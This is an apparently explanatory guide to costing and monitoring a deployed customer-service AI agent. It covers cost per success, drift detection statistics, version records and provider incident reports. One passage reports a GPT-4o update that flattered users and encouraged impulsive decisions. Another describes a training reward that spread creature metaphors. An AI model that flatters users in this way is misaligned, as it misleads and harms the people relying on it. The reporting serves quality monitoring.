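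Salesforce offers prices that don't depend on whether the agent succeeds. The Pricing Conundrum lists them as $2 per conversation or about $0.10 per action, so the two cost the same when a conversation takes about 20 actions. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, the buyer pays for the extra actions under per-action pricing, but Salesforce absorbs the cost under per-conversation pricing.

The price per outcome is only part of a buyer's cost per success. Suppose an agent that, like Fin, charges $0.99 per outcome handles 1,000 refund requests. It gets 700 right, gives 100 customers a wrong answer that they don't dispute, and passes 200 to staff without charge. The buyer is billed for 800 outcomes, which comes to $792, or $1.13 per correct case. Staff work adds $1,200, bringing the total to about $2 per request before any losses from the 100 wrong answers.

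### How to make the figure look better

The easiest way to lower the cost per success is to give the agent only easy tasks. Suppose agent A correctly handles 570 of 600 simple requests and 230 of 400 difficult ones, its usual 80% success rate. If the shop sends all the difficult requests to staff instead, the agent's cost per success falls from $0.50 to $0.42. But staff now handle 430 cases instead of 200, and the cost per request, including staff, rises from $1.60 to $2.82. This may still be worthwhile if the agent makes expensive mistakes on difficult requests, so the shop should compare the full cost of both arrangements.

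A loose test of success has a similar effect. If agent A's unnoticed failures count as successes, its success rate appears to be 90% and a success appears to cost $0.44. The shop can also leave costs out of the calculation. Without the judge and human review, a run costs about $0.25 and a success about $0.31. The shop's accounts also miss the burden on customers, such as having to explain a problem twice, unless the shop links repeat contacts about the same order.

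The shop can guard against this by reporting a few other figures next to the cost per success:

| Figure to report | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Cost per request received, including staff time | hard cases that the shop has moved to staff |
| Success rate in a random sample that people check | a loose test or a biased judge |
| Estimated losses from unnoticed failures | savings that exist only in the accounts |
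| Repeat contacts and waiting time | work that the shop has moved to customers |
| Median and 95th-percentile cost per run | a few very expensive runs |
| Share of runs with an unknown outcome | successes counted before complaints arrive |

The median and the 95th percentile matter because, as Erol and colleagues note, two agents with the same expected cost can carry very different risks. If one run in 100 costs 30 times as much as each of the others, the average rises by 29% and the median doesn't change. Even the 95th percentile would miss such rare runs, so the shop should also list the day's most expensive ones and read their traces.

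Cost per success is uncertain because the success rate is an estimate. With the 200 human labels from the earlier example, the true rate could plausibly be between 77% and 87%. At $0.40 a run, a success then costs between $0.46 and $0.52, so a two-cent change from one month to the next may be only sampling error.

Timing can also distort the figure. Complaints arrive long after the bill, so the shop should divide the cost of November's runs by the number of those runs that succeeded, and revise the result as complaints come in. If it divided November's spending by the cases closed in November, cases left over from October would make the agent look cheaper than it was.

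## Drift and version traceability: incident reports and the arithmetic of detection

When the refund agent's success rate falls by more than chance can explain, something has drifted, perhaps the agent, the customers, or a service the agent depends on. The most detailed public accounts of drift come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have traced users' complaints to particular changes in their own products.

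### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which came out on April 23, 2026, explains why some users had found the coding agent getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
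| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change on purpose. Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts, and at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort had scored slightly lower in Anthropic's tests but was much faster on most tasks. The tests had therefore detected the decline, but Anthropic considered it worth the gain in speed, and many users disagreed. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

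The second change contained a bug. The model's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see why it took earlier steps. To make idle sessions cheaper to resume, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd tool choices. The clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

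This code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a new session and finishes within minutes would miss it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

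The third change was a prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, and one test showed a 3% drop. With enough tests, one will show a drop by chance, but this drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation.

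Because the three changes affected different sessions at different times, together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March and at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of tests for each model on every prompt change, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality.

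### Server faults in August 2025

A product can also get worse when nobody has changed its prompt or settings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the servers that run its models. On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

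About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's message went to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

Two more faults appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other came from the compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's TPU chips. A model picks each token from a list of likely candidates, and this fault sometimes removed the most likely one. Anthropic had unknowingly avoided the fault since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem. It then removed the workaround because it thought it had fixed the cause.

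Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routing change.

Early accounts of an incident can also be incomplete. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status page, listed two faults as resolved. Three days later it added another model to those affected by the second fault. The postmortem then described three faults and a routing fix that was still rolling out on Amazon's platform. A customer deciding which August runs to recheck would have gotten a different answer each time, so customers should keep their traces until the final account is out.

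### When the measures look good

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that better detection of falling scores wouldn't have caught. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Tests before release had generally looked good, and users in a small live experiment seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

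None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI noticed the problem within days, changed the system prompt on April 27 and started restoring the old version on April 28. A larger experiment would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because users liked the flattering answers. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signal, and the live experiment relied partly on the same kind of rating. If the shop tuned the refund agent's prompt to improve customer ratings, the ratings would no longer be a good test of the prompt, and payment records would be a better one.

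OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower change. Over several versions, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but OpenAI didn't find the cause until the pattern became more obvious in a later version.

Splitting the traffic by personality showed OpenAI where to look for the cause. A "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic. OpenAI then discovered that a training reward for this personality favoured creature words and that the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the personality. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

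Sometimes no single change explains the complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation by the team behind OpenAI's coding agent. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Accuracy also fell each time the agent summarised a session's conversation to free up space, and this was happening in more sessions. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

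The team improved its feedback command so engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that served the conversation. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn code on or off for some users. Sixty independent switches allow more than a quintillion combinations, far too many to test.

The investigation missed at least one fault. According to Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI had shipped it on October 1, 2025, in version 0.43 of the command-line program. The fault changed environment variables, the settings that a program passes to the commands it runs, and some of those commands quietly fell back to another way of working. Tibo's team had tested every version from 0.40 onwards, including releases from before and after the fault, but the fault appeared only with certain environment layouts and produced no obvious error message. Fitch, an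 outside developer, reported it in January 2026, more than three months after it shipped.

### What to put in the version record

These cases suggest most of the fields that the refund agent's version record needs:

| Field | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the name requested and the name in the response | a provider may substitute another model |
| Reasoning effort | the value in force, even if it is the default | Anthropic changed the default |
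| Prompt | a fingerprint of the full text | one added instruction hurt coding quality |
| Tool definitions | a fingerprint of names, descriptions and fields | a reworded description can change which tool the model picks |
| Cache and context settings | what the program removed or summarised | Claude Code discarded reasoning |
| Document index | policy edition and date of the index | old policies can stay searchable |
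| Guardrails | versions and thresholds | a new rule can cause refusals |
| Judge | model, prompt and software version | a stricter judge makes the agent look worse |
| Experiment group | every trial that included the run | two experiments hid Anthropic's caching bug |
| Server pool | platform, region and the provider's request identifier | Anthropic misrouted requests |

Standard trace fields cover both the requested model and the model that responded, which can differ. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors rerouted GPT-5.3-Codex requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to a post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, notices telling users about the switch were still only planned. A developer who recorded only the requested model could have blamed a new prompt for GPT-5.2's mistakes.

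The program should build the record from what it actually sends. An entry of "effort: default" stays the same when the provider changes the default. A fingerprint of the prompt, unlike a version number updated by hand, changes with every edit, even an accidental one. The program should leave out text that varies between runs, such as the date, before computing the fingerprint, or runs of the same version will look like different versions.

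The shop can't see which of the provider's servers handled a request, but it can store the provider's request identifier and include it in a complaint so the provider's engineers can look up the server.

With these fields, the main faults at Anthropic separate as follows:

| Fault | Affected traffic | Split that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | sessions that kept the default | effort in force |
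| Discarded reasoning | sessions resumed after an hour | program version, then idle time |
| Instruction to write less | sessions with the new prompt | prompt fingerprint, separately for each model |
| Misrouting | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | server pool |

The shop can calculate idle time from the timestamps in the trace, even though it isn't a version field. The bug would also have shown up as a drop in cached tokens after a long pause. A record of what changed is generally much more useful when the team can combine it with facts about the run.

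The effect of the instruction to write less is harder to isolate because Anthropic shipped it on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched to the new model got both changes at once. Users who stayed on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got only the new prompt, so comparing their sessions before and after April 16 separates the prompt's effect from the model's.

### Finding out what drifted

Older research on drift mostly concerns changes in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds changes in the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the rules for refusals. For the refund agent, five kinds of drift matter most:

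| What drifts | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | more people return gifts in January | fixed test tasks score the same, but the mix of requests changes |
| Model | the provider updates its servers | fixed test tasks change while the shop's own versions don't |
| Tools | the order lookup starts returning the wrong date | failures stop when the agent gets stored results from before the change |
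| Documents | a new policy edition omits an exception | failures cluster around one edition |
| Judge | the judge's model changes | last month's stored runs get different grades |

Input drift can lower the success rate even when the agent handles each type of request as well as before. In the earlier cost example, the agent correctly handles 95% of simple requests and 57.5% of difficult ones. If difficult requests rise from 40% to 50% of the total, its success rate falls from 80% to about 76%. The shop can check for this by applying this month's success rates for simple and difficult requests to last month's mix. Here the result is still 80%, so the drop came from the change in the mix.

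The shop has less control over model drift because a provider can change a model without renaming it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists additional training, compression and edits to a hidden system prompt among the possible changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for such changes from outside the providers. They monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for more than four months.

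Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary a little even when the model stays the same, so they compared each day's averages with the next day's. They flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The study found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be more stable. None of the four providers contacted confirmed a change; two didn't answer and two declined to share details. The study found no changes at OpenAI, but the data are compatible with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

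This method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for hourly testing on a set of algebra questions. But only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. A change in probabilities also doesn't mean that answers got worse. The method would be a poor way to find a fault like Anthropic's misrouting, because if 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is only an 18% chance that any of 24 hourly checks will be misrouted.

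Comparing one answer from each day gives much weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and one that failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. But if the model gets such a function right 90% of the time, there is a 9% chance of a pass followed by a failure without any change.

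### How many runs it takes to notice

To compare two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the shop needs approximately this many runs in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (5% significance). The 0.84 gives the shop an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power). Anthropic didn't publish how much misrouting reduced success, so suppose it cut the rate from 90% to 60% in the affected runs:

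| Comparison | Success rates | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Every run gets slightly worse | 90% and 87% | 1,770 |
| 0.8% of runs get much worse, measured in the total | 90% and 89.76% | 248,000 |
| 16% of runs get much worse, measured in the total | 90% and 85.2% | 740 |
| Affected runs against unaffected ones | 90% and 60% | 29 |

At 1,000 runs a day, the shop would need about eight months of data before the fault and eight months after it to notice the 0.8% case in its total. If it can isolate the affected runs, it needs about 29 of them, which arrive in less than four days. An exact test for small samples would need closer to 40, which take five days to arrive. This difference in detection time is the main reason to keep a detailed version record.

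Isolating the affected runs reduces the data needed most when a fault is rare. If a fault affects a share *s* of runs, the change in the total shrinks in proportion to *s*, so the number of runs needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/*s*². The number of runs needed to collect a fixed number of affected ones grows only as 1/*s*. A fault that is ten times rarer therefore takes about 100 times as much data to find in the total, but only ten times as much if the shop can isolate the affected runs.

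These figures assume that the shop knows whether each run succeeded. If people label 200 randomly chosen runs a week, labeling 1,770 would take nearly nine weeks for each version, and the team would probably change the prompt again before then. The automated judge in the earlier examples can grade every run, but its errors shrink the measured drop from three points to 1.7, so the shop would need about 4,100 runs per version instead of 1,770.

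The formula also assumes that runs are independent. With sticky routing, one unlucky customer could produce ten bad runs in a row, and those ten runs contain less information than ten from different customers.

### Repeated looks and many slices

A monitor that runs every day has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the shop compares each day's runs with a long-term average at 5% significance, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95^30), even if nothing changes. Similarly, checking a single experiment ten times at even intervals as results come in raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

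The shop could decide in advance to check only once, but then a serious fault might run for days. A sequential method allows it to check after every run. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* describes such a monitor by its alarm time, the moment when the evidence for a change crosses a chosen threshold. One well-known method, CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, keeps a running score *S*:

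*S* after a run = max(0, *S* before the run + *w*)

For detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 87%, *w* is ln(0.13/0.10), or about +0.26, after a failure and ln(0.87/0.90), or about −0.03, after a success. While the success rate stays at 90%, the successes pull the score back towards zero, but the score drifts upwards when failures become more common.

With an alarm at *S* = 5, the shop would get a false alarm about once every 38,000 runs, or every five to six weeks. If the success rate fell to 87%, the alarm would come after about 900 runs on average, or less than a day. This is faster than comparing two groups of 1,770, partly because the method treats the old rate as known. If the true rate had been 88% all along, false alarms would be far more common.

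Splitting the data also creates more chances for false alarms. If each of the ten version fields has four values, there are 40 slices to check, and on average two will look significantly worse by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 slices, this raises the number of affected runs needed to detect the 90%-to-60% fault from 29 to 61, still far below 248,000. Combinations of two fields would add another 720 slices, so the team should check only those it has a reason to suspect.

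Some popular drift scores give false alarms on small samples. The population stability index (PSI) compares how often each category occurs in two periods. If *a* and *b* are a category's shares in the first and second period, then

PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*)

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) above 0.25 is a major change. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that models recommend, split the answers to each question into two halves of five and found a median PSI of 0.63, although all the answers came from one 36-minute run and another test found no drift. The index is more reliable with more data. If the shop samples 50 requests from each month and sorts them into ten categories, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.36. With 5,000 requests from each month, it produces about 0.004.

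### Gradual rollout

In a gradual rollout, the shop gives a new version to a small share of customers first and compares their results with everyone else's. Both groups make requests on the same days, so a January rush of returned gifts affects them equally. The size of the first group determines which faults the shop can find:

| Share of customers with the new version | Time to detect a fall from 90% to 87% | Time to detect a fall from 90% to 60% |
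|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 11 days | 5 hours |
| 50% | 3.5 days | under 2 hours |

These times assume 1,000 runs a day with immediate verdicts. The shop could start at 1% to catch severe faults while they affect few runs, then move to 50% for several days to look for smaller ones. Ruling out a three-point fall at 1% would take more than three months. Complaints about wrongful refusals take weeks to arrive, so some verdicts will always come after the rollout has finished.

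Each customer should stay in one group. Otherwise, a customer could start a conversation with the old version and finish it with the new one, and so belong to neither group. The shop should also change the model and the prompt in separate steps, because changing them together would show only their combined effect.

Gradual rollout doesn't catch every fault. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, but the three server faults still got through. The misrouting affected few requests for more than three weeks, until an unrelated change made it affect many more. Old versions therefore need monitoring long after their rollout ends.

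### Prompt experiments and daily test tasks

Before a rollout begins, the team can run the old and new prompts on the same test tasks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* did this with two small open models. For one of them, Qwen 2.5, adding general rules to the prompt changed the results as follows:

| Task | Passed with the old prompt | Passed with general rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Extract data in a strict format | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
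| Answer from sources, with citations | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Follow instructions about form | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Total | 50 of 90 | 48 of 90 |

The total barely changed, so a team that tracked only the average would have missed a collapse in citations. With the other model, Llama 3, the same rules seemed to help slightly with citations (passes rose from 19 to 22), though that difference could easily be chance. The paper ran each test once and checked only for citation markers and expected words, so its exact rates mean little elsewhere. Its results are still a good reason to test each model separately, as Anthropic now plans to do, and to report each task separately.

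The team can also run fixed test tasks every day, even when it hasn't changed anything. Because the tasks stay the same, a lower score can't come from a change in customers. Suppose the shop runs 50 refund tasks four times a day, for a total of 200 runs. At a 90% success rate, chance alone would move the daily score by about four points either way if every run were equally likely to succeed. The score varies less if some tasks nearly always pass, and the shop can calculate how much from the repeated runs. A three-point decline would still take a week or so to confirm.

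Cost may keep teams from running such tests for long. At about 33 cents a run, excluding human review, 200 runs cost about $65 a day, or 16% of what the shop spends on real runs. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The shop could run 40 tests a day and pool the results over a week, but it would notice small changes later.

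The tests should follow the same path as customers' requests, with the same program, settings and provider. If they all come from one machine, sticky routing may send them to one group of servers, and they would miss a fault elsewhere. Some tests should also reproduce the awkward conditions of real use. To catch a bug like the one in Claude Code, a test would have to start a conversation, wait more than an hour and then continue.

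The shop should keep part of the test set unchanged and add new tasks as it discovers new failures. If it replaced the whole set at once, it couldn't tell whether a change in the score came from the agent or from the new tasks.

### Faults that never reach a report

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often agents drift. Complaints from users or staff prompted nearly all of the investigations, so a fault that people don't notice may never lead to a report. Claude Code and Codex also have many expert users who can often tell when code is worse, but a customer who gets a wrong refund decision has no earlier answer to compare it with.

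Companies also choose what to publish, so Anthropic's detailed accounts don't show that its products fail more often than those of a company that publishes nothing. The accounts come from the company responsible for the faults, and outsiders can rarely check its explanations. None of these reports gives the fall in task success that users experienced, so the 30-point fall in the calculations above is an assumption.

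The shop can roughly estimate how many of its faults go unnoticed. Suppose that in a year its monitoring detects ten faults and customers' complaints reveal eight, four of which the monitoring also detected. Monitoring caught half the faults customers found. If it catches half of all faults, there were about 20, and the shop knows about only 14 of them. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are hard to find through either monitoring or complaints. For instance, customers rarely complain about receiving too much money, and a monitor that compares each refund with the order record will miss an overpayment if the record has the wrong price.
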